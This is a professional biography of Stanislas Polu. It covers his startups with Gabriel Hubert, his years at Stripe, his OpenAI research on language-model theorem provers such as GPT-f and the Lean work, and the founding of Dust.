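# Stanislas Polu: a professional biography, from startup engineering to OpenAI and Dust

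## Education, a first company with Gabriel Hubert, and Stripe (2004–2019)

Stanislas Polu is a French software engineer and entrepreneur who works in Paris. He and Gabriel Hubert, another French engineer, built a company that analysed photos on social media and sold it to Stripe, the American online-payments company, in 2015. Polu stayed at Stripe for four years, then spent three years at OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, researching language models that write mathematical proofs. He left in 2022 to start Dust, again with Hubert. Dust sells software that lets a company's employees build AI agents for their own work.

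A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text and can therefore generate it. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. An AI agent is a language model that follows instructions and uses tools to carry out a task in several steps.

Most of the dates below come from me.sh's *Stanislas Polu*, a third-party profile page, so they deserve some caution. The later dates have better support. In Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, a podcast interview with Polu, the hosts said he left Stripe in July 2019, joined OpenAI that September and left OpenAI in September 2022, and he accepted all three dates.

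| Dates | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | École Polytechnique, near Paris |
| 2007–2009 | Master's degree in computer science, Stanford |
| July 2009 – June 2010 | Oracle |
| August 2010 – February 2015 | First company with Hubert: Bipsly, Crowd, Teleportd, Nitrogram, TOTEMS |
| February 2015 – July 2019 | Stripe |
| September 2019 – September 2022 | OpenAI |
| September 2022 onwards | Dust |

Dust's founding date is somewhat unclear. *Dust's Gabriel Hubert and Stanislas Polu*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, dates the founding to early 2023, a few months after Polu left OpenAI.

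### Education and a year at Oracle

Polu studied at École Polytechnique, one of France's elite engineering schools. While there, according to me.sh, he co-founded Kleonet, an online file-storage service, in 2004 and worked on it into 2005. He spent the summer of 2006 on a research fellowship at Purdue University in Indiana. In 2007, between Polytechnique and Stanford, he interned at the search company Exalead, where he worked on rules for extracting meaning from web pages. He spent the following summer at Apple.

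Polu told Latent Space that at about sixteen he was fascinated by the idea of making computers think, but that it didn't work. At Stanford he took a class with Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher. Polu remembers it covering older, feature-based computer vision and A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a set of options, but not deep learning. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the method behind every language model he later worked on. Google's experiment with a network that learned to recognize cat faces came a few years after the class. Polu found AI fun, but he had studied it just before the field changed, and he spent the next decade on other work.

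He considered a PhD in systems rather than AI (systems is the branch of computer science that includes operating systems and databases), but decided to get a job instead. He joined Oracle, the database company, as a member of technical staff in July 2009 and left after less than a year.

### From Bipsly to Teleportd

Hubert, like Polu, had a Stanford degree. The two have been building things together for over twenty years, according to Hubert's biography from RAISE Summit, a technology conference. The biography mentions his work in 2025, so their partnership would date to about 2005, when Polu was at Polytechnique.

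Me.sh dates Polu's work on their company from August 2010, while the company's own press release, in Startupbusiness' *Teleportd raises 1m dollars from Connect Ventures, Betaworks and angels for Nitrogram*, dates the founding to mid-2011. The earlier date probably includes work on the first product, Bipsly, which offered location-based deals.

Over the summer of 2011 the founders dropped Bipsly for photo search, according to The Next Web's *Teleportd lets you search photos shared on Twitter, Instagram and more* (2011). They kept some of the server software and moved into a much less crowded market. The new app, first called Crowd, got them into Mini Seedcamp in London that August, an event run by the European startup accelerator Seedcamp, and then into the larger Seedcamp Week in September. Their pitch there relied heavily on the idea of teleporting to anywhere in the world to see what was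 going on, so they renamed the app Teleportd. By October they had funding from Seedcamp and a free iPhone app in the App Store.

The app showed a world map covered in photos that people had just posted on Twitter, Instagram, Foursquare and PicPlz. The zoomed-out map showed only the newest images, and zooming in on a place brought up older ones as well. Within weeks of the release, the trade site Journalism.co.uk recommended the app to reporters in its *App of the week* column. The founders thought they could make money from promoted search results, advertising matched to a user's location and searches, and curated photo feeds sold to newspapers or travel sites. The Next Web reported that Le Monde and Le Figaro had shown interest in the feeds.

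By June 2012 the company was trying to find events itself, rather than relying on users to know where to look on a map. Timo Elliott, a technology blogger who met Hubert at the LeWeb London conference, described the method. Elliott (2012), in *Teleportd*, put the intake at more than six million tweets a day, or about seventy a second, some with links to photos that carried geographic coordinates. An "online density clustering algorithm" then searched for regional spikes in photo activity. Density clustering groups points that lie close together and treats isolated ones as noise, so it doesn't need the number of events or their locations in advance. "Online" here means that the program updates its groups as each photo arrives. The software then analysed the hashtags and phrases in each cluster's posts to find related material.

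The hard part was deciding which clusters indicated an event. People photograph Times Square and the Eiffel Tower all day, so early versions of the system kept flagging the dense clusters there even when nothing unusual was happening. The program needed a baseline estimate of normal activity to compare each spike against. Hubert told Elliott that finding the right baseline was one of the company's biggest problems, and that false alarms became rarer as the team built up a longer history of data and adjusted its algorithms.

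It is difficult to judge how well Teleportd detected events, because the company chose its own main example and Hubert gave no figures for missed events or remaining false alarms. In that example, Teleportd spotted the appeal of the rapper Tupac's hologram at the Coachella festival several hours before the mainstream press. Still, the founders were confident enough to show live examples in a service called Detectd. They also opened an API that let other developers' programs request photos by place, time and search term.

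The company aimed to make money by licensing photos to the media. When the system found a promising event, it automatically wrote to the people who had taken the photos and offered to license them. About a quarter had agreed so far. By then the company had six people and had just come third in the conference's startup competition. Hubert spoke for the company in London, and Polu had explained the architecture at a meeting of Twitter developers in Paris.

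### Nitrogram and TOTEMS

Teleportd was a consumer product, but Polu and Hubert noticed that most of its heaviest users were professionals who wanted the photos for a brand, an event or a marketing campaign. So the team built a product for them in two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Nitrogram turbocharges brands' Instagram campaigns with powerful analytics* (2012), and launched it as Nitrogram in early October 2012.

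Customers entered an Instagram account or hashtag, and Nitrogram fetched the last 3,000 matching photos. It then showed how many people had liked or commented on the photos and how many people the photos had reached in total. This took about ten minutes for a popular tag such as #converse. Customers could also arrange selected photos in a gallery for a website or Facebook page. Polu pitched the product by saying that brands had been relying on "a variety of disparate tools", and that rival gallery products were either free, with no moderation or analytics, or good only for photo contests.

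Two weeks is less surprising given that the team already had software to build on. That November, The Next Web's *Can Instagram analytics be a business?* (2012) explained that Nitrogram had begun as an internal project to adapt Teleportd's photo-sorting software to what brands needed. By then the founders meant to make it the company's main business and had raised $1 million to do it. Connect Ventures, a new London fund, led the round. The other investors included Betaworks, a New York company that builds and backs web products, and the chief executives of Seatwave and TransferWise, who invested as individuals.

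In the press release, the founders reported that user numbers had grown by more than 20 percent a week since the launch. Over about seven weeks, that compounds to a little under fourfold, but they did not give the starting number. The argument for demand was that people were posting close to 20,000 Instagram photos a day that mentioned Nike products, and Nike wanted to use them. The company had its headquarters in London and its developers in Paris.

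Unlike Teleportd, which had drawn on four networks, Nitrogram drew only on Instagram. This made its analysis deeper but left the company exposed to Instagram's decisions. In August 2013 Instagram changed its terms of service for companies that used its API, and Nitrogram's founders understood that they would eventually have to give up the name, presumably because it contained "gram". They renamed the company TOTEMS on June 11, 2014, in a message preserved in Instagramers' *Nitrogram is renaming as TOTEMS* (2014). The analytics product became TOTEMS Analytics. A second product, which matched brands with Instagram users who might promote them, was already called TOTEMS and became TOTEMS Connect. By then the company had hundreds of brands as customers, and thousands of Instagram users had signed up for Connect.

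The founders used five names, but Crowd and Teleportd were the same app, and Nitrogram and TOTEMS Analytics were the same product. They changed direction twice, from deals to photo search and then from photo search to marketing. Both times they carried over software from the product they were leaving.

Polu told Latent Space that he had made "a gazillion mistakes" at the company and that it never grew beyond ten people. In another podcast interview, MLOps Community's *Agents & the $40M Bet on Multiplayer AI* (2026), he remembered that he and Hubert were young and had "absolutely no clue about what we were doing", but that it was fun. He didn't list the mistakes in either interview. Judging from the outside, two possible ones are spending a year on a consumer app whose best users were businesses, and building the company on another company's API.

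He also worked on open-source software. His GitHub page lists Breach, a web browser he wrote in JavaScript and intended other programmers to modify. Good First Issue's *spolu repositories* lists it with about 5,400 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. A related project, a shell for running desktop applications, last changed in July 2014, which suggests that he did this work during the TOTEMS years.

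### The sale to Stripe

Stripe almost certainly acquired TOTEMS, or at least closed the deal, in 2015. The Org, a site that tracks companies' structure, dates the acquisition to February 2015, and Polu's me.sh profile shows him changing employer that month. RAISE Summit's biography of Hubert gives the year as 2014.

The exact day is less clear. *Timeline of Stripe* gives February 14, citing the startup database Crunchbase, while *TOTEMS*, an entry in the mergers database Mergr, gives February 27. Mergr's entry is doubtful because it also places the company's headquarters in Ketchikan, Alaska, but the Crunchbase date has no other support and is not much more reliable. The evidence supports no date more precise than February 2015. The 2014 date may refer to the start of the talks, or it may be a slip of memory.

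The one account of how the deal came about is a machine transcript of a short French video, posted as traeai's *我们拒绝了 Pinterest 选择加入 Stripe* ("We turned down Pinterest and chose to join Stripe"). It needs to be treated with care because the speaker is not identified, though the details fit only Polu or Hubert. He says an offer from Pinterest, the image-sharing site, made the founders ask which company they dreamed of joining, and they settled on Stripe. They were total "fan boys" and had been its first customer in Europe. They soon met John and Patrick Collison, the brothers who founded Stripe, who turned them down after a very quick process and then changed their minds. By his account, the main obstacle had been that the founders' holding company was English and Stripe had no experience of buying European companies.

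Parts of this check out. Stripe opened in Britain in August 2013, its first European country according to *Timeline of Stripe*, so a startup with a London headquarters could well have been first. The Org lists TOTEMS as Stripe's second acquisition. The claim about European companies is less certain, because a news report cited in *Timeline of Stripe* describes the team behind Stripe's first acquisition, a task-management app called Kickoff, as Belgian.

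### Stripe, 2015–2019

Stripe sells software that lets a website accept payments with a few lines of code. Investors had valued it at $3.5 billion two months before it bought TOTEMS. Hubert worked at Stripe for five years on geographic expansion and product, then became chief product officer of Alan, a French health company. Polu was a software engineer in San Francisco. He has talked much more about Stripe as a place to work than about his own code. He told Latent Space that he had been happy to be "on the ground, pushing the machine". He also said he had worked with Greg Brockman, through whom he later joined OpenAI.

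Stripe grew from about 150 people to 3,000 while he was there. His fondest memories are of the period from 150 to 500, when the company worked well despite having very little management. He has been trying to understand why ever since, and he gave MLOps Community a theory that he called "slightly bullshit".

The theory is that Stripe was running a flocking algorithm. Programmers can make a simulated flock of birds move around obstacles without a leader by giving every bird the same simple rules. The group's behaviour emerges from those rules. Polu names three: distant attraction, which pulls birds together from afar; local separation, a small force that pushes close neighbours apart; and alignment, which keeps them heading the same way.

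Polu thinks attraction at Stripe came from email. The company had an early culture of open writing, mostly on mailing lists that anyone could read, and some employees spent a lot of time sifting through them. When they saw two people in different parts of the company writing about the same subject, they told the two to talk to each other. Separation came from trust. If a colleague said they were handling something, everyone else stopped thinking about it and nobody checked on them. Alignment came from a vision simple enough for anyone to remember. Stripe was a payments API for developers, and the remaining work was to fill in a big grid of countries, payment methods and payout methods, most of which was still empty.

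This appealing story is one happy engineer's memory of a company that was doing extremely well, and he doesn't compare it with a company that had similar mailing lists and failed. The analogy is also loose in places. Separation stops birds from colliding, and trust between colleagues resembles it only in keeping people out of each other's way.

Polu was most doubtful about the alignment part, but it is the easiest to check. *Timeline of Stripe* lists launches in four Nordic countries in June 2015, in Singapore and Japan in the autumn of 2016, and in Hong Kong and New Zealand in the summer of 2017, when Stripe also added the Chinese payment services Alipay and WeChat Pay. That does look like people filling in a grid. But in February 2016 Stripe also launched Atlas, a service that helps founders incorporate a company in the United States, which doesn't fit the grid. The simple picture probably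 describes the early years best. Polu and Hubert valued the theory enough to make it an operating principle at Dust.

His own time at Stripe ended less happily. He moved back to Paris while still working for the company and found it hard to be nine time zones away from his team. The arrangement also left him with spare time, he told Latent Space, and he used it to look at AI again. Programs had learned to play Atari games, excitement over self-driving cars was at its height, and he wanted a project that would matter outside a game. He was already trying out ideas when he left Stripe in July 2019.

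## Joining OpenAI and the first theorem prover, GPT-f (2019–2020)

Polu tried self-driving vehicles, computer security and mathematics before he settled on one of them. He told Latent Space that he took them in decreasing order of their direct effect on the world.

Polu and some friends tried to make radio-controlled cars drive themselves, and he almost started a European company for self-driving trucks. He gave up the idea because the business looked heavily operational and the team didn't seem right. He also realised that a bug of his might one day kill a family.

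Next he worked with a friend on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to find bugs. Conventional fuzzers use evolutionary algorithms, which make quick random changes and build on the promising ones. Polu instead tried a transformer, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, and rewarded it for inputs that got further into the program's code. It didn't work at all, because an evolutionary algorithm could try vastly more inputs in the time a transformer took to produce one.

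That left mathematics, and Polu began with SAT solving, which means deciding whether some choice of true and false values for its variables makes a logical formula true. Around the same time, OpenAI was setting up a team to work on reasoning.

### Getting into OpenAI from Paris

Polu's contact there was Greg Brockman. According to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman joined Stripe in 2010, became its chief technology officer, and left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI. He and Polu overlapped at Stripe for less than a year, but that was long enough for Brockman to know Polu was a good engineer.

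Through Brockman, Polu got in touch with Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and had co-written the 2012 AlexNet paper, which helped set off the deep learning boom, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Polu had no PhD and had never done research, but Sutskever was keen to try working with him and invited him to interview in San Francisco.

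He passed, and Bob McGrew of OpenAI phoned to ask when he was moving. Polu said he had just settled in Paris and wasn't coming. He jokes that the offer vanished on the spot. After a few more conversations, OpenAI agreed to take him on as a contractor, though he says he felt like an employee.

Most of OpenAI's computing power went to training the GPT models, and smaller research teams shared the rest. Polu's view was that nobody should really manage researchers, but whoever allocates the computing power can still show them where the priorities are. Researchers could work on whatever they liked, but a project that didn't fit OpenAI's mission wouldn't get computing power. Polu would ask for a certain amount and come back a few weeks later with evidence of progress. Strong negative results counted too, and he thought they were often harder to get and more interesting than positive ones. A project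 that colleagues found exciting got more and more compute until it peaked, and then its share might fall almost to zero as the researcher started something else.

Mathematics fitted OpenAI's mission, so he generally got what he needed. The hosts cited a blog post in which he put his total at more than 10,000 fine-tuned models and 10 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Those hours are equivalent to roughly 380 chips running continuously for three years.

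The reasoning team had its own manager, but Sutskever advised it closely, and Polu had direct access to him in the first years. Polu describes himself in this period as a trainee researcher with good engineering skills, and Sutskever as his coach. He was surprised by how much time Sutskever spent going from team to team to explain where the company should head. Sutskever told them that transformers were general enough to learn anything, given enough scale. Polu remembers this belief as older than the published "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power.

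### Why formal proof

Polu combined language models with formal proof because each made up for a weakness in the other. Transformers are creative but make mistakes. Formal systems catch every mistake, but their automatic methods are mechanical and don't produce ideas. If a model proposes steps and a checker rejects the invalid ones, the system can still find a proof when most of the proposed steps are wrong.

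His fuzzing project had the same basic design as GPT-f, with a model guessing and a program testing the guesses. A slow but well-informed guess is probably more useful in mathematics than in fuzzing, because random changes to an input often reach new code, whereas a random formula almost never advances a proof.

The checker also provided a way to generate training data. In ordinary mathematics, somebody has to read a model's proof to find out whether it is right. The checker offered what Polu called "perfect verification" in his interview with Sequoia Capital, so it could grade any number of attempts, and the successful ones could become new training examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned Go in a similar way, from games it played against itself. In the same interview, Hubert recalled that Polu also had a practical argument, that maths would lead to software and software to everything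 else.

### Metamath and one small proof

Polu and Sutskever presented the first result of this work, a prover named GPT-f, in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). The "f" stands for "formal".

Polu and Ilya Sutskever built GPT-f for Metamath, a minimal formal proof language with a single rule. To prove a goal, one picks a theorem already in the library and replaces its variables with terms so that its conclusion matches the goal exactly. The theorem's hypotheses, with the same replacements, become the new goals. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

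This simplicity made Metamath easy to connect to a language model. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, and the current goal and the list of earlier theorems fully describe the state of a proof at any point. The main library, set.mm, held about 38,000 theorems. The drawback is that the steps are tiny. A Metamath proof is around 10 to 20 times as long as the informal text it formalises, compared with 1 to 3 times in Lean, and adding two nine-digit numbers takes 48 steps on average.

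Polu and Sutskever's own example is a proof that (3 + 2) = 5. A sensible first step uses the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. To match the goal, A has to be (3 + 2) and C has to be 5, but B could be anything. No mechanical rule supplies a useful B, and this is the kind of gap they hoped a language model could fill. If the model writes (4 + 1), two goals remain:

- (3 + 2) = (4 + 1)
- (4 + 1) = 5

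The second is the library's definition of 5, so it closes at once. The library's own proof, *3p2e5* in Metamath Proof Explorer (2004), shows one way to finish the first. It applies the same kind of theorem again, with ((3 + 1) + 1) as the middle term. That term equals (4 + 1) because 4 is defined as (3 + 1). It also equals (3 + (1 + 1)) because addition is associative, and this equals (3 + 2) because 2 is defined as (1 + 1). The associativity theorem also requires 3 and 1 to be complex numbers, and the library already has both facts.

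GPT-f received each goal as a line of text and continued the line with a theorem's full statement, rather than its name, and a list of replacements. In the thread *GPT-f paper* (2020) in the Lean community's online chat, Polu explained that the checker looked the statement up in a table of library theorems and rejected it if it wasn't there or came later in the library than the theorem being proved. The checker then checked that the replacements were grammatical and that the result matched the goal. In his user guide, *Introduction to OpenAI's Proof Assistant for Metamath*, Polu warns that even 2 + 2 = 4 is ungrammatical without brackets around the sum.

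The checker tests only whether a step is valid, and a valid step can still be useless. If the model had chosen 7 as the middle term, the step would have passed, because (3 + 2) = 5 follows from (3 + 2) = 7 and 7 = 5. But nobody can prove either of those equations, so the search would have needed some other way to abandon the step.

### Choosing which goal to try next

GPT-f's search kept many partial proofs open at once. For each goal it chose, it took 32 suggestions from the model, removed duplicates, and added the goals from every valid step to a queue. A standard search did this 128 times, and the researchers ran four separate searches per theorem.

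The first version ranked open goals by the model's confidence in the steps that led to them. If the model gave those steps probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, the goal's score was

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ

and the search took the goal with the highest score. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a goal two steps deep, with each step at 0.5, ties with a goal one step deep at 0.25. Every further step can only lower the score. This pushed the search towards trying many short beginnings and away from following one promising line to its end.

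The score is also an imperfect guide because it tracks how likely the model was to write the steps, rather than whether the remaining goals can be proved. Polu and Sutskever therefore trained the same model on a second task. They ran searches on the training theorems, labelled each goal by whether the search had proved it, and taught the model to predict the label. The value of a goal was its predicted chance of success multiplied by the chances of the other goals from the same step, because a step only helps if all of its goals can be proved. In the example, if the model gave the two goals chances of 0.8 and 0.95, both would get a value of 0.76. With 7 as the middle term, a well-trained model would give both goals values near zero.

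They then searched again using these values, added the new proofs and labels to the training data, and retrained. They did two rounds of this process, which was an early and limited form of the expert iteration that Polu later used with Lean.

### What GPT-f achieved

The library yielded about three million proof steps. Polu and Sutskever set aside about 1,000 proofs for testing during development (validation) and another 1,000 for a single final test. GPT-f proved 56.22 percent of the theorems in the final test. The previous best was 21.16 percent, by MetaGen-IL, a system from Mingzhe Wang and Jia Deng. The validation results show where the improvement came from. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

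| System | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|
| MetaGen-IL, the earlier best | 21.16% |
| Transformer with 160 million parameters | 28.96% |
| About 700 million parameters | 31.58% |
| Pre-training on web text and mathematics | 42.56% |
| Two rounds of training with the value function | 47.21% |
| 32 searches per theorem, each twice as long | 56.50% |

More than nine percentage points of GPT-f's final score came from a more extensive search with the same model. That was a fair use of computing power, but the 47 percent score is better for comparing GPT-f with the other models in the table.

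Pre-training, the general training a model gets before it sees any Metamath, made the biggest difference. Ordinary web text raised the larger model's score to 39.61 percent, and a mix of computer code, mathematics papers and questions from the site Math StackExchange added another three points. Size made little difference for models trained only on Metamath. With pre-training, going from 160 million to 700 million parameters added almost eight points, but a model with 1.5 billion did no better than the one with 700 million. Polu and Sutskever suspected that the training set was too small for the largest model, or that the validation theorems were unevenly difficult.

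It is less clear what pre-training contributed. Polu and Sutskever thought the models might have learned more than syntax from it, because pre-training on the full mix beat pre-training on computer code alone. But the margin was one point, or about ten theorems, which is weak evidence. Jason Rute, who wrote a long summary of the paper for the Lean chat, wondered whether the model was learning terminology and how to match brackets, or somehow memorising common proofs.

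The value function had a clearer benefit. Two rounds of only adding newly found proofs to the training data raised the larger model's score from 42.56 to 43.15 percent. With the value function as well, it reached 47.21 percent.

Some evidence also supported the original hope that a language model could invent useful terms. One theorem states that if n and (n + 1)/2 are both natural numbers (counting zero), then some natural number m satisfies n = 2m + 1. GPT-f began its proof by supplying (n − 1)/2 as m. It seemed to invent a term in another proof too, but Polu and Sutskever traced that term to a library theorem the model had memorised.

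Lample, Lachaux and colleagues later beat the record, proving 65.4 percent of a held-out set of Metamath theorems with a new search method. Guillaume Lample was working on the same problem at Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris, and Polu calls himself and Lample "frenemies".

### How mathematicians received it

Metamath's users saw GPT-f's work months before the paper appeared. In March 2020, Polu told them in a mailing list thread, *Deep Learning powered proof shortening* (2020), that he had submitted a set of proofs shorter than the ones in the library. His team had noticed them while testing the prover, which was given only the statements, not the existing proofs. Eventually, 23 were accepted into the library. Polu and Sutskever believed that no deep learning system had contributed to a formal mathematics library before.

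Alexander van der Vekens looked at GPT-f's shorter proofs of four theorems he had originally proved. The largest reduction was from 33 essential steps to 16. He was impressed, especially because the community had recently run its own program for shortening proofs across the library. He also noted that he had written the original proofs in his first year with Metamath, and that in each case one well-chosen theorem accounted for most of the reduction. GPT-f had therefore found library results that a beginner had missed, which was useful but well short of new mathematics. A day after Polu's announcement, another user, Benoit, found a shorter proof than one of GPT-f's. Benoit also suggested two harder theorems, and Polu reported after a weekend of searching that the prover had failed on both.

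When the paper came out, David A. Wheeler questioned its claim to be first, because computers had been producing formal proofs for decades. Polu replied in the mailing list thread *GPT-f paper* (2020) that the claim covered only deep learning. He admitted the distinction was "extremely arbitrary" but said "it would have been a shame not to take it".

Wheeler also asked why artificial examples had helped so little. The team had generated proofs of arithmetic and simple algebra, and performance fell when these made up 5 percent of the training data instead of 1 percent. Polu thought this was because the generated proofs were too unlike the rest of the library. They did help with problems of the same kind. With 100 example proofs of nine-digit addition, the larger model's success rate on new ones rose from 12 to 76 percent.

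The Lean users' main objection was cost. Rute pointed out that one round of searches over the training theorems took 20,000 GPU-hours, or about $20,000, and doubted that anyone outside a large laboratory could build such a system. Polu accepted the figure but explained that it was for generating data, and that training the model took only 500 to 1,000 hours. Christian Szegedy, who worked on a rival prover at Google, wrote that his team had built a very similar system more than half a year earlier. It seemed to perform about as well as their existing prover, but it was so much more expensive to run that they couldn't justify it. The idea behind GPT-f was not unique to OpenAI, but Polu's employer was willing to pay for it.

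He also wanted people to use it, and in July 2020 he announced an online tool in *OpenAI Proof Assistant for Metamath* (2020), another thread on the mailing list. Users entered a goal, asked the model for steps, and could override its suggestions at any point. Polu's team formalised more than 200 theorems and exercises this way. Within weeks Thierry Arnoux had published a proof made with the tool, probably the first by an outside user. Arnoux had to supply the less obvious first step, but found the suggestions after that quite good. When another user got stuck on an algebra exercise, Polu conceded that the models were still not very good at basic algebra because the library contained so little of it.

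The tool never had many users, and in 2023 someone on the mailing list reported hearing that OpenAI had shut it down for that reason. Polu had told Lean users in September 2020 that he was exploring a version for them.

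## Moving to Lean and olympiad problems (2021–2022)

Metamath was poorly suited to competition problems because even a simple exercise can take hundreds of its tiny steps. Polu's next three papers therefore used Lean, a proof assistant (software that people or programs use to write and check formal proofs). Lean's users write proofs with tactics, commands that each carry out one or many low-level steps. Some tactics run their own search. For example, nlinarith tries to prove an inequality by multiplying and adding inequalities it already has, including any that the user supplies as hints.

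In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) tried to prove in both Lean and Metamath that if a² + b² = 2, then ab ≤ 1. In Lean, the model proved it in one line by calling the tactic nlinarith with the hints that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The last hint matters most, because it expands to a² + b² ≥ 2ab, which gives 2 ≥ 2ab. Without hints, nlinarith fails on this problem. In Metamath, GPT-f found no proof, because rewriting the goal would have taken too many small steps. In Lean, the model only had to guess a useful expression, and nlinarith did the algebra.

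Lean proofs are typically about ten times shorter than Metamath proofs, according to *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022). Lean also had an active community, with hundreds of contributors to its main library, mathlib, and mathematicians were using Lean to check recent research.

### More training data from existing proofs

Shorter proofs also meant less training data. Mathlib contained only about 128,000 human-written tactic steps, compared with three million in Metamath's library, and a large model soon starts memorising a dataset that small. In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) showed how to get many more examples from the same proofs.

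When Lean runs a tactic proof, it builds a detailed internal version called a proof term. For example, one theorem is that if two integers a and b differ, then a − b isn't 0. The human proof assumes that a − b = 0 and uses a library lemma to get a = b, which is a contradiction. The researchers could remove the part of the proof term that uses the lemma. Lean then shows that the hole needs a proof of a = b, and which facts are available there.

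They did this for every part of every proof term and turned the results into nine kinds of exercise. For example, the model had to name the next lemma, write the missing part, or pick out the facts that part used. The model trained on the resulting examples, about 21 million of them, alongside the human tactic steps, hence the name "co-training".

After general pre-training, a model trained only on the tactic steps proved 32.2 percent of 3,071 held-out theorems. Co-training raised this to 48.4 percent. A search using a fixed list of tactics and no language model proved 9.9 percent. With dropout instead of the exercises, the model proved only 33.6 percent. Dropout is a standard way to reduce memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, so the exercises probably taught the model something useful as well as keeping it from memorising.

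The researchers also checked whether the model had seen the answers. They found the names of some test theorems in the web data used for pre-training, occasionally with proofs. Leaving out 755 suspect theorems lowered the best score by one point. A harder test used 2,807 theorems added to mathlib in the five weeks after the researchers collected their data. The model proved 37.1 percent of these, but many were routine, and the search without a language model proved 21.8 percent.

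More than a third of the proofs the model found were shorter than the human-written ones, and a small sample of these led to 19 changes to mathlib. The team also released a tactic that let Lean users get suggestions from the model.

Jesse Michael Han, the first author, was a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh and OpenAI. He and Floris van Doorn had written a Lean proof that the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. Han's GitHub account hosts the code for the search and the extra exercises. He later founded Morph Labs and is now chief executive of Math, Inc., which builds AI systems for formal proof, according to AI Engineer's *Jesse Han*.

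Jason Rute, who had questioned the cost of GPT-f in the Lean chat, published the program that extracted the human tactic steps, then moved to IBM Research. The paper doesn't specify what Yuhuai Wu and Edward Ayers did. Wu, then at the University of Toronto, had co-written a generator of artificial inequalities that later inspired one of Polu's. He went on to Google and Stanford. Ayers moved from Cambridge to Carnegie Mellon.

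### miniF2F

Library theorems are a flawed test of mathematical reasoning. Many are technical lemmas that matter only inside one system, and each system has its own library, so researchers can't compare scores across systems. In August 2021, Kunhao Zheng, from Polu's old school École Polytechnique, released miniF2F with Han and Polu. It is a set of 488 formal statements meant to work across systems. "F2F" stands for "formal to formal" and comes from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by turning formal problems into formal proofs.

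| Source | Statements |
|---|---|
| MATH, a dataset of competition-style exercises | 260 |
| AMC, American high-school competitions | 90 |
| Other school and undergraduate material | 68 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 40 |
| AIME, a harder American competition | 30 |

More than half of this "olympiad-level" benchmark therefore comes from MATH, whose exercises range from easy to hard. The team split the statements into validation and test sets of 244 each, with the same mix of sources. The Metamath and Lean versions came first, and versions for two other proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL Light, were still incomplete. The benchmark included little geometry or combinatorics because these were hard to express in most systems.

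A trained person needed about 15 minutes to formalise a statement. When a problem asked for an answer, the team usually wrote the correct answer into the statement, so the prover only had to prove it correct. This can make a problem much easier. In the paper, GPT-f proved 51.4 percent of the MATH algebra statements, while GPT-3 solved 6 percent of algebra problems in plain English, but GPT-3 had to find the answers itself, which weakens the comparison.

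The first scores on the test half showed how much tactics helped:

| Prover | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f in Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed list of Lean tactics, no language model | 18.0% | – |
| GPT-f in Lean, with co-training | 24.6% | 29.2% |

Each attempt is a whole proof search, not a single guess. The fixed list gives the same result every time, apart from timeouts, so rerunning it was pointless.

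### Expert iteration

When AlphaZero played Go against itself, its opponent improved at the same rate, so the games stayed at a useful level of difficulty. A theorem prover has no opponent, and if a statement is too hard, the search fails and the prover has nothing to learn from. In the 2022 paper, Polu and his co-authors used a large collection of statements of varied difficulty in place of an opponent. The statements didn't need proofs, which made them much easier to produce.

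The training method was expert iteration, a longer version of GPT-f's two rounds of search and retraining:

1. The researchers trained a base model on mathlib's human proofs and some of the co-training exercises.
2. The base model searched once for a proof of each of about 25,000 mathlib theorems. The researchers used the successful searches to train a first prover, which could also estimate how long a goal's proof would be.
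3. The prover searched for proofs of every statement in the collection. Each search explored up to 512 states of the proof and tried eight tactics at each.
4. The researchers kept the successful searches. The steps of each proof became examples of good tactics, and every goal became an example for the length estimate, including goals that the search had visited but not proved.
5. They went back to the base model and trained it on the human steps plus everything collected so far, without duplicates. This produced a new prover, and they returned to step 3.

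The length estimate determined which goal the search tried next. The model sorted goals into eleven buckets, from 0 for "no proof found" to 10 for the shortest proofs. If it gave bucket b a probability of p_b, the goal's value was

(p₁ + 2p₂ + … + 10p₁₀) / 10

A goal that seemed equally likely to have a very short proof or none would therefore get a value of 0.5. Unlike GPT-f's value function, this one also favoured short proofs.

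A small invented example shows how easy statements can unlock harder ones. Suppose the collection contains these three inequalities:

- **Easy:** a² + b² ≥ 2ab
- **Medium:** a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca
- **Hard:** a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ ≥ abc(a + b + c)

The first follows from one hint, that (a − b)² is never negative. The second needs three such hints, one for each pair of variables. The third follows from applying the second twice, first with a², b² and c² in place of a, b and c, and then with ab, bc and ca.

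Suppose the first prover writes the right hint for the easy inequality one time in ten, but the right hints for the medium one only one time in 10,000. With eight suggestions for the opening goal, it has a 57 percent chance of solving the easy inequality and less than a 0.1 percent chance of solving the medium one. Eight more searches with the same model would barely help. But if training on the easy proof makes such hints more common, raising the chance for the medium inequality to one in twenty, the next search has about a 34 percent chance of solving it. If it succeeds, that proof becomes training data for the hard inequality.

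Polu and his colleagues tested whether this happens. They wrote a program that generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones up to six times, and gave the model human proofs only for 100 separate, easy examples. Expert iteration eventually proved only six of the 800 inequalities built from the most combinations, but repeated search without retraining proved none of them.

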